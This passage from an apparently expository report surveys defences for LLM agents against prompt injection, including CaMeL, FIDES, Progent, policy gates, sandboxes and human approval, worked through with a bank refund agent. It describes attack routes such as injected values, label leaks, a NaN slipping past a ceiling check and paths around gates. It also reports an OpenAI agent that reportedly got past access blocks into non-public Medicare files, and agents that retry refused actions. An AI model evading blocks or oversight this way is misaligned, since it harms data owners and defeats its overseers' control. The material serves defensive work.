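If the quarantined model extracts an email address from a hostile document, it may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the file there. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap in the pattern. In CaMeL, the privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A purpose-built interpreter runs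 the program and tracks which variables came from which others. Each value carries capabilities, which are tags recording its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy and can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

CaMeL assumes that the user is honest, which a bank cannot assume of everyone who emails it. The trusted request in the refund example therefore has to be the bank's own standing instruction, with the customer's email as data. The privileged model might write this program:

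```
email   = read_complaint(case)
claim   = quarantined_model(email, fields=[fee_type, amount, dates])
charges = fetch_charges(case.customer)
match   = find_duplicate(charges, claim)
if match:
    refund(match)
```

Nothing in the email can add a line to the program. The interpreter tags `claim` as untrusted because it came from the email, and `charges` as trusted because they came from the bank's records. But `match` depends on both, so it is untrusted too, and a policy requiring trusted inputs for refunds would block Orla's legitimate refund. The bank would have to write an exception, which could accept `match` because `find_duplicate` returns only charges that appear twice in the bank's own records. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain such policies, and that users who must approve too many exceptions may stop reading the requests.

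Tests show how much those policies limit ordinary work. AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks and a set of injected attacks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when an adapted version of CaMeL ran on the full set, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59, though a few attacks succeeded against it.

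In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the effect of the policies from the effect of splitting the models. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times each. With policy checks off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With checks on, it completed 18 with either model, which suggests that the policies set the limit rather than the models' abilities. Among the attacked runs that finished, five attacks succeeded with checks off and none with checks on.

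Few attacks succeeded even without checks because most of them need a tool that the plan for the user's task never uses. Garby and colleagues found this in 97 of the 144 pairs of banking task and attack. For example, if the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions, an injection that tries to send money fails because the program has no line for sending money. Policies matter for the other 47 pairs, where the plan already includes the tool that the attacker wants.

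Garby and colleagues also found two defects in how CaMeL tracks information. The interpreter raised a variable's label only when the program ran the branch that changed the variable, so the absence of a change could reveal a secret. The loop that retries failed programs was not tracked, so each retry could leak a little more. *The LLMbda Calculus* addresses both defects with a language whose tracking rules they proved correct in the proof checker Lean.

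A bank might well give reading and paying to separate agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show that agents can be insecure together even when each runs CaMeL, because text that one agent treats as untrusted data can reach the next as a trusted request. On their multi-agent benchmark, with data policies off, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels reduced this to 0.0%. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL checks one call at a time and has no natural way to express a rule about a whole run, such as a requirement that every disputed fee eventually gets an answer.

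### FIDES and its successors

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also hides untrusted text from the planning model. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, code stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, but the conversation then counts as untrusted. FIDES chooses one action at a time, so it can base each action on earlier results, whereas CaMeL's program has to cover every case in advance.

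In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* instead describes FIDES as leaving enforcement to the language model.

Labels in FIDES can also record how much information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy could accept an untrusted "yes" where it would refuse an untrusted sentence. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests.

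With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 injections succeeded across the benchmark. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policy checks were off and none when they were on. With the checks on, completion rates ranged from 41% for travel tasks to 59% for workspace tasks. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1 raised the travel figure to 68%, because o1 handled the variables better. However, a better model cannot complete tasks that the policy forbids. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is meant to prevent.

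Three successors are meant to recover some of the lost tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the quarantined model call tools, as long as the labels permit each call. Garby and colleagues report that turning on strict policy checks still reduced the number of Slack tasks it completed from 15 to 8 of 21, compared with 7 for CaMeL.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, a system built on FIDES that gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can choose steps that comply. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 73% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 57% for FIDES. It also did better than FIDES with o3-mini and o4-mini, but worse with GPT-4o (43% against 50%), so the extra planning seems to help only when the model reasons well.

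Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, uses endorsement, which lets a plan declare in advance that a particular untrusted value is acceptable. Without endorsement, Randori completed 30 of 48 tasks instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus, and 26 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5.

| System | Models | Banking tasks completed | Successful banking attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 48 |
| FIDES, checks on | GPT-4o | 52.5% | None |
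| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2; MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5%; 37.5% | None in finished runs |
| Randori | GPT-5.2; Qwen3.7-plus; MiMo-v2.5 | 75%; 75%; 64.6% | 2 of 1,296 runs |

The models differ and there are only 16 banking tasks, so these figures cannot rank the systems precisely. But zero successful attacks came with a large loss of useful work, and two attacks succeeded against the system that recovered most of that work.

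Labels also miss some leaks by design. FIDES does not track what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. If the refund agent contacted an outside debt adviser only when a customer's balance was low, even a blank message would reveal that the balance was low.

### What still gets through

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had changed the file. CaMeL failed on the same case in its original evaluation, and Debenedetti and colleagues placed it outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. Labels can prevent the attack only by forbidding the task, because the user has asked the agent to rely on the file.

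Narrow fields reduce the problem because a field that accepts only dates, unlike a free-text "reason" field, has no room for an instruction. But a well-formed value can still be false. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by reading its screen. Attackers who controlled part of the screen could not add steps to the plan, but they could push the agent into a harmful branch that the plan already contained. Guda and colleagues show that an audit afterwards can detect an injected value if the outcome departs from the bank's policy, but not if the policy allows the outcome.

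Redaction can also miss identifiers, especially those that don't look like identifiers. Orla's transactions might include "Transfer from M Brennan" or "St Brigid's car park". Guda and colleagues' procedure logs redaction as complete even when the detector found nothing to remove. That entry proves only that the detector ran, so the fields may still contain identifiers. The bank could estimate the miss rate by planting known names and numbers in test emails and counting how many reach the model. It would also need to protect the log, because a log that stores raw emails contains everything that redaction removed.

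Removing every identifier would not make Orla anonymous. She may be the only customer who paid a £40 card fee on both 3 and 5 March, so someone who knew about her complaint could recognise her record. Replacing the dates with "March" would make her harder to identify, but the agent needs the exact dates to find the duplicate charge.

Even when the boundary works as intended, it can remove information the model needs to decide a case. Suppose the bank replaced Orla's card twice that week, so both fees were correct. The only reason to refund one would be Tom's promise on the phone, which extraction removed. Because the field "other matters raised" is set to "yes", the bank's software sends the case to a member of staff without passing the text to the model. The lender's system likewise referred roughly one in five cases to human reviewers, including those that needed information outside the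 fixed fields. If the bank added a field for promises made by staff, the agent would settle more of these cases itself, but any customer could also use the field to claim a promise that staff never made.

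## How does a command boundary limit what an agent can do?

A data boundary still lets some hostile text reach the model, and that text may lead the model to propose a payment the bank never intended. The command boundary determines whether the proposal has any effect. Its main part is the policy gate, and the agent's credentials and sandbox limit the damage if the gate wrongly allows a call or a call bypasses it.

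### From a proposed call to its effect

1. **Typed request.** The model outputs a tool name and a few arguments, each of a fixed type, such as a dispute reference, a card token and an amount in pounds. Code rejects anything that does not fit. An amount is much easier to check than a free-form command, which an attacker can write in many equivalent ways.
2. **Identity and permission.** Software outside the model attaches the agent's identity and the customer whose case is open. The gate checks whether this agent may use this tool at all.
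3. **Argument check.** The gate compares the arguments with its rules and with the bank's own records. A type check cannot replace this step, because an attacker's card token has the same format as the customer's.
4. **Decision.** The gate allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person.
5. **Execution.** A separate program, the executor, makes the payment. It holds the credential, a secret key that the payment system accepts as proof of identity. The key should work only for refunds and expire quickly, and the agent's own process should never hold it.

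The agent's process always runs inside a sandbox. The refund agent does not need to start programs or save files, so the operating system can forbid both and let the process connect only to the gate. A coding agent needs far more freedom, so its sandbox is harder to design.

### The refund rule in code

Suppose the bank allows only one refund per dispute, of up to £200, to the card used to pay the fee. The £100 approval limit still applies, so staff decide on refunds between £100 and £200. The agent cannot issue a refund above £200, even with approval.

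```
function decide_refund(call, session):
    if session.agent is not "refund-agent":       refuse("identity")

    dispute = bank.disputes[call.dispute]
    if dispute.customer is not session.customer:  refuse("customer")

    charge = bank.find_duplicate_charge(dispute)
    if charge is none:                            refuse("no duplicate")
    if call.card is not charge.card:              refuse("card")

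    limit = smaller of 200 and charge.amount
    if not (0 < call.amount <= limit):            refuse("amount")
    if not bank.claim_refund(dispute):            refuse("already refunded")

    if call.amount > 100:                         refer("staff approval")
    allow()

on any error:                                     refuse("error")
```

The function ends at the first refusal, referral or permission. The gate also refuses any tool that has no rule.

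Suppose Orla Brennan's complaint is dispute D-7731, and the bank's records confirm that it charged the £40 fee to card K-90417 twice. In the first run, the model proposes the correct refund. In the second, a crafted value in the extracted fields leads it to propose refunding a different card.

| Check | £40 to card K-90417 | £40 to card K-55208 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent: pass | Refund agent: pass |
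| Customer | Orla's dispute and Orla's session: pass | The same: pass |
| Duplicate charge | The bank took the fee twice: pass | The same: pass |
| Card | This card paid the fee: pass | Another card: **refuse** |
| Amount | No more than the fee or £200: pass | Not reached |
| Earlier refund | None: pass | Not reached |
| Decision | **Allow** | **Refuse** |

The bank could make the function even safer by removing the card argument. The executor would then look up the card itself, so the model could not name the wrong one.

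The amount check accepts only values inside the permitted range. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a prototype gate that instead refused amounts above a ceiling. It let through NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", because NaN is not greater than any number. A range check refuses NaN because it is not inside the range.

To enforce the limit of one refund per dispute, every copy of the agent must share the same record. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents with a joint budget of $100,000, where one may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If each checks only its own limit, together they can overspend. Similarly, two copies of the refund agent could each find that Orla has had no refund and both pay her. The `claim_refund` function therefore has to check and mark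 the dispute in a single step, so that only the first attempt succeeds. The bank's software must undo the mark if staff reject the refund or the payment fails.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Most developers build agents on a framework, a software library that runs the loop of model outputs and tool calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three frameworks that all control which tools an agent can use but do not check the values in each call by default.

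Mellafe Zuvic's audit covers the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. In one test, a fixed model output contained a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a mock payment system, while Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, refused the same call. Stripe's toolkit lets developers list permitted actions and use a key with restricted permissions. Such a key can permit refunds in general, but the toolkit does not check whether a particular customer should receive a particular amount.

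The audit found unsafe defaults, which developers can fix in all three by adding the missing check. It did not cover any checks Stripe runs on its own servers. But a bank that assumes its framework authorises each payment may have no argument check, and there is some weak evidence that developers seldom add restrictions. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the agent configuration files in a sample of public code declared permission boundaries, but calls this figure only indicative because the software that searched for declarations was fragile.

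The omission matters more with low-cost models, which a bank handling thousands of small complaints has an obvious reason to choose. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with injected instructions that presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. The 12 low-cost models attempted the action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models.

ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that learned from each refusal. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test, but that is far too few to show that it rarely blocks legitimate calls.

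### Allow-lists, policy languages and proofs

The simplest rules are allow-lists, which name the permitted tools, recipients or accounts. Staff can easily read and audit them. They work well when the permitted values stay the same, as with a merchant that has one payout account, but poorly when the right value depends on the case. For example, a list of every customer's card would let the agent send Orla's refund to another customer.

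Policy languages can express conditions on a call's arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present one in which each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet stated conditions. A simplified rule for Orla's case might be:

```
allow issue_refund when card == "K-90417" and amount > 0 and amount <= 40
```

Progent first checks the rules that forbid calls, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. Its conditions compare arguments with fixed values, so software would have to look up Orla's card and insert it into the rule. Enforcing the limit of one refund per dispute would require a separate record, or an update that removes the rule allowing the refund after payment.

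Writing such rules for every task would be slow, so Progent has a language model draft a policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and Progent applies it automatically. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval. A hostile document may therefore persuade the drafting model to request more privileges, but it can't grant them without that approval.

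On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user, so the results depended partly on the drafting model's judgement. With the initial policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, none succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

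Mellafe Zuvic objects to any policy that comes from a model, because an injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the rule that should stop it. Progent's solver addresses this problem for later policy changes but not for the first policy, which the model drafts from a request that Shi and colleagues assume is honest. A bank cannot rely on that assumption, here or in CaMeL, so it should write its main limits by hand. Progent supports this with general rules whose prohibitions a model-written policy cannot override.

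A command boundary can require a mathematical proof that an action complies with policy before the action runs. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes that compliance staff write policies in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, a model from the company Harmonic, then translates each policy into the language of the proof checker Lean 4. When an agent proposes a trade, software turns the proposal into a mathematical statement that the trade complies, and the trade runs only if Lean can verify a proof of that statement.

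A command boundary suits duties that can be written as a formula. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, for example, requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. A duty to deliver good outcomes for customers is much harder to write this way.

The weak point is the translation, because Lean can prove that an action satisfies the translated rule but not that the translation matches what the regulator meant. If Aristotle turned "at most £200 per dispute" into "at most £200 per payment", Lean would approve five payments of £200 for one dispute, because each one satisfies the translated rule. Sterling acknowledges the same limit in a different design with proved guarantees, which will enforce a badly specified rule exactly as written.

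Rashie suggests using a WebAssembly sandbox, which gives programs no file or network access by default, to protect against a malicious translation. The sandbox would confine code, but a wrongly approved trade would still go out through the firm's normal gateway.

Rashie offers a design and a roadmap but no measured compliance results. The quoted checking time of five microseconds comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a policy language. Amazon used Lean to verify Cedar's components, for example by proving that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. Proving once that a gate applies its rules correctly is a more modest use of Lean than Rashie's, and it is already deployed at large scale.

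The refund rule does not need a proof for each payment. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small Python checks on tool arguments and database records. It found that besides blocking violations, the checks can raise the share of tasks an agent completes, because they stop changes that would have made the task impossible to finish.

### How much protection does each layer add?

Jing measured the layers separately, using an agent that runs commands and edits files on a Windows computer. The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 plainly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous commands disguised to evade the rules, 31 attempts to change an approved action or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight variants, from an agent with no controls to the full deployed system. The main attack success rate covers the 117 disguised commands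 that could run.

| Variant | Attack success rate | False denial rate |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that searches the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Gate that accepts only typed requests | 22.2%, from 18 attacks | 0% |
| Full gate, executor and audit | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a check for changes to approved files | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

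The last two variants differ only in the sandbox, so the sandbox accounts for the fall from 30.8% to 7.7%. A gate that reads commands can miss a file location written in an unusual way. The operating system has to work out which file a command refers to before opening it, so disguising the location helps the attacker much less.

The sandbox also caused all the false denials. The raw count was 11 of 54 normal tasks, but five of these only read data, and Jing's simulation had wrongly treated them as attempts to write. The corrected count is six, or 11.1%. All six occurred because the gate allowed writing in places where the sandbox did not. A bank could avoid some of these refusals by making the two sets of permissions match.

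The deployed system still wrongly let through 23.0% of dangerous actions (its false-allow rate), compared with 29.7% without the sandbox. Jing's main figures count every request for human approval as approved, because an agent running alone might approve its own request. They therefore overstate the risk for an organisation where a competent person answers these requests.

For comparison, Jing gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised commands. A model that asked for approval, as the prompt required, still counted as permitting the action, so the 78.1% overstates how often the models disobeyed. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 48.7%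 to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

Claude Opus 5, judged by the majority of its five answers, permitted 89.8% of disguised commands and failed to carry out 3.3% of normal tasks. The deployed system permitted far fewer attacks but refused more legitimate work. The gate's results use the same counting rule but cover the full set of cases, so the comparison shows the direction of the difference better than its size.

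Jing designed, built and tested the system alone, in one implementation on one computer. The 7.7% also comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and five of those took effect, a rate of 7.6%. The close match is misleading because the simulation had also predicted five successes, but for five different commands. In one of the real successes, the agent deleted a file outside its permitted folder, on a disk volume where the sandbox did not restrict deletion.

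A direct test gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing compared 88 commands with the real sandbox on and off. Turning it off let 45 commands run that it had refused, and every command that ran with it on also ran with it off. The sandbox clearly mattered for this agent, though the 7.7% figure may not hold for another system. A sandbox would probably matter less for the refund agent, which sends typed requests and has no command line in which to disguise anything.

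The benchmark also exposed four defects in Jing's code, and separate tests showed that the log could lose records when several programs wrote to it at once.

### Routes around the gate

A gate can refuse only the calls that reach it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes complete mediation, in which every call passes through the gate, as "an assumption, not a guarantee", and it is the assumption most likely to break. A bank can test the gate's code thoroughly and then rarely change it, but anyone who adds even one tool, plug-in or stored password may create a new route around it. The gate's own records will not show calls that take this route, because the gate never receives them.

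An agent can often achieve the same effect through several tools, as Li and colleagues found with Gemini CLI. *Metis* (2026) argues that a gate must therefore report which paths it covers. Progent has a similar gap in one of its two modes, in which it sits between an agent and its external tools. This mode requires no change to the agent, but it misses the agent's built-in tools.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) includes these routes in its security claim. It lists the ways an agent can change something, including through files, commands, network requests, code repositories and memory, and pairs each with a test that tries to bypass the gate. The guarantee doesn't cover any route that a deployment leaves open.

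If staff overlook a route around the command boundary, credentials and sandboxes can still block it. *Stop Means Stop* describes a test in which the agent's process could connect only to programs on its own machine. When an unprotected tool tried to make an outside connection, the operating system refused, so the omission caused a fault that staff could notice instead of a silent leak. The bank can protect payments in the same way by making the payment system accept only the executor's key and giving the agent no permission to write to the payments table. The bank has to check every stage of a payment, because some systems first authorise a sum and collect it later in a separate call.

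### Harm through permitted tools

Complete mediation does not stop a harmful action that the rules allow. *DelegateGuard* (2026) tested a gate on five kinds of workflow, using the model Qwen2.5-7B. The gate reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked information from 38 of 45 to nine, and all 45 ordinary runs finished without a wrongful refusal. All nine remaining leaks came from code review, where the agent's job included writing comments that outsiders could read, so the gate could not simply remove the commenting tool.

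The refund rule has a similar weakness. It limits each dispute to the amount of a real charge but doesn't limit the number of disputes. A fault in the function that finds duplicate charges could produce thousands of small refunds, all allowed by the rule. A daily cap on total refunds would limit the loss if every copy of the agent shares the same cap.

An agent may also keep trying to get past a refusal. In one *DelegateGuard* test, the gate refused a forbidden transmission, the model proposed it again, and the gate refused it a second time.

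In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of an Australian Medicare statistics service, according to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*. The Australian government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Three other government systems may have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’...* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI angered officials by taking months to disclose the breach. The AI Incident Database does not name a missing limit, so the case cannot show which control would have prevented the breach.

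The case shows why a bank should decide in advance what happens after a refusal. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. The default is an error message with an instruction to try other tools or arguments. This helps an agent recover from an honest mistake, but it also encourages a misdirected agent to keep trying other calls. The bank could give the refund agent the reason for the first refusal, then end the run after the third and pass the request to staff.

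## When does human approval stop harmful actions?

The bank's policy gate refers every refund between £100 and £200 to staff. Referral prevents a loss only if staff recognise a bad refund and the payment that goes out is the one they approved. Software can enforce the second condition, but the first depends mostly on how many requests each person has to read and what evidence comes with them.

### What should a person decide?

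Human approval takes staff attention and can delay urgent changes, such as a correction to the bank's own policy. A bank should therefore require it only when code cannot determine whether to allow an action. For example, the gate already refuses refunds to the wrong card, so no reviewer needs to see them.

For the remaining actions, the obvious test is the size of the possible harm, and the £100 limit is based on it. Reversibility also matters, because the bank can correct an entry in its own ledger but can't unsend a letter. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could undo an action, because this can differ between two actions of the same type. For example, deleting a file matters little if a backup exists.

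A new kind of case is a reason to require human approval, because the bank wrote and tested its rules on cases it had already seen. When it introduces a new fee, for example, it could require staff approval for the first fifty refunds of that fee, whatever the amount. An action's legal effect can also make human involvement necessary even when little money is at stake, as with the signatures required by Part 11 and the oversight required by Article 14 of the AI Act. Morrison Foerster also lists operating volume among the OCC's factors, since nobody can carefully approve thousands of actions a day.

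Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions its coding agent, Claude Code, can take without approval. The agent can read and search files without a check, because neither changes anything. It can also edit files inside the user's project, where version control lets the user review the changes. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a second model that stands in for a human approver. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a class of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

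Reviewers will not always agree on which actions are risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compared reviewers' labels for 125 agent actions, weighted towards difficult cases. Agreement on which were risky was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a bank tells staff to "escalate anything risky", each person will apply the instruction differently, so the bank needs written criteria with examples.

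### Approving first, or watching and stepping in

Under the OCC's framework, a person who watches an agent instead of approving each action needs both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene", according to Morrison Foerster's summary. For payments, that ability depends mostly on time. If a refund leaves the bank within seconds, a supervisor who checks a dashboard every hour can't stop it. The bank could give the supervisor time to intervene by holding refunds in a queue.

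Watching does have one advantage over approving each action, which is that it can reveal patterns. A supervisor who sees 300 refunds of the same fee in one morning may suspect a fault in the function that finds duplicate charges, while someone approving the refunds one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

Users of coding agents tend to switch from approving each action to watching the agent work as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without individual approvals in roughly 20% of them, while by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Resilient Cyber calls this a deliberate change of strategy, whereas The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*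 stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The data don't show whether the extra interruptions catch what individual approvals would have caught. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that watching works only if users are technical and attentive enough to notice the agent going off course, and that this gets harder as the agent writes more ambitious commands.

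A bank that relies on a person to monitor an agent has to test how that person takes over. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring whether the alert fires in the right cases, how long the person takes to acknowledge it, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. The refund agent should take no action during that time.

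### What makes an approval sound?

Suppose the bank has charged a customer a £140 late-payment fee twice, and the agent proposes a refund. The reviewer might see this:

| On the reviewer's screen | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Refund £140 to card K-71830 for dispute D-8120 | The exact call that will run |
| Two late-payment fees of £140, on 6 and 7 May, both paid with this card | The bank's records |
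| The customer's email, marked as unverified | The mail store |
| Referred because the amount is over £100; all other checks passed | The policy gate |
| Two earlier refunds to this customer since January, £65 in total | The bank's records |
| The bank cannot recall this payment | The payment system |

Code should fill in the approval screen, because a summary written by the model could repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations.

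Many real approval prompts leave out information that the reviewer needs to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents' use of files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The reviewer also needs to see the earlier steps, because an action that the rules allow can complete a sequence that they forbid. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore includes an interface that links a proposed action to the steps before it and shows their combined consequence.

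The approval must then apply only to what the reviewer saw. Jing does this with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact bytes, which changes if the file does. The gate records the digest when it judges the action, and the executor computes it again just before running the file. Jing's first version tied the approval only to a description of the action. In a test with seven ways of altering a file after approval, two of the altered files ran and deleted a decoy. After the fix, none ran. In the larger benchmark, the executor's recheck raised the share of altered actions blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

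An approval should also work only once. An early version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8% of an agent's attempts to reuse an old approval. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. The executor itself records that it has used an approval, so a fault in a later step cannot leave the approval valid.

If nobody answers a request within a fixed time, Jing's gate refuses it and attributes the refusal to no individual, so that the log doesn't credit a member of staff with a decision they never made. The bank still owes the customer an answer, so an expired request should go back into the queue rather than become a rejected claim.

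Finally, whoever proposes an action must not approve it. Accountants call this separation of duties, and Jing notes that it is centuries older than computing. The bank can enforce it by accepting approvals only from authenticated staff accounts, which the agent cannot use. Having a second agent approve the first one's proposals is a poor substitute. Agents can in effect approve their own requests "by routing through each other", according to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, and two agents built on one model may make the same mistake. The rule also applies to an employee who tells the agent to issue a refund. That employee is the proposer, so a colleague should approve the refund.

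### Why retries need a count

Single-use approvals can fail to prevent duplicate actions when a message gets lost. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves one transfer of $500. Software issues a single-use token, a digital pass for that action, and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation never reaches the agent, which reasonably tries again. A system that only records which tokens have been used treats the retry as a new request, issues a new token and sends another $500, although the user approved only one transfer.

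Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat an action when its outcome is uncertain, using three families of models and 282 high-risk actions. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% when the acknowledgement was missing, 46% after a timeout and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

Their remedy is to count uses of the approval itself. Let b be the number of times the user agreed to the action, which for a payment is normally 1. The system must ensure that

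N(effects) ≤ N(admitted) ≤ N(issued) ≤ b,

where N(issued) is the number of permissions the software creates from one approval, N(admitted) is the number it lets through to execution, and N(effects) is the number of times the action really happens. Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, works in three steps.

1. It stores one record for each combination of action and confirmation. A repeated request returns the existing record and creates no new permission.
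2. Before calling the payment system, it marks the permission as in use, in a single operation that only one copy of the agent can win. It also creates a key for this payment.
3. The payment system returns a receipt with the same key, and CapLease marks the permission as spent.

If the receipt goes missing, CapLease retries with the same key. The payment system recognises the key and returns the earlier result without paying again. If the payment system ignores the key, CapLease can still limit how many attempts it admits, but it can't guarantee that the money moves only once.

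Xu and colleagues ran 12,000 tests in which they killed and restarted the process at different points, using a receiving system that honoured the key. CapLease allowed no duplicate payments or other duplicate effects. A plain server-side ledger with the same records gave the same protection, so a bank does not need a special token. However, its software has to recognise when the agent requests the same action in different words. Converting calls to a standard form reduced the share of equivalent calls that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%.

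The refund agent is partly protected because its gate permits only one refund per dispute. For a goodwill payment that belongs to no dispute, only the approval's use count would prevent a repeat payment. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing the approval's identifier and count outside the prompt. Agent software shortens long conversations and sometimes rolls them back to an earlier point. Either step could remove the only sign that the agent had already used its approval.

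### How often do reviewers notice?

Human approvers are prone to automation bias and to approval fatigue, the loss of attention as requests accumulate. Most of the recent measurements come from studies of programmers.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern safe commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented and only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are more open to disagreement, which may explain some of the gap, but users may also be reading plans and approving prompts without reading them.

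In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers had refused.

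Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts with the classifier. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. People guarding their own files might do better, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half. The classifier looks less impressive on real cases. In an earlier test on 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped a user's instructions, it missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

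Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether a review worked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have revealed the particular fault. Someone reviewing a refund for a duplicate charge, for example, might confirm that two charges appear on the account but not check whether the bank sent two replacement cards, in which case both charges are correct.

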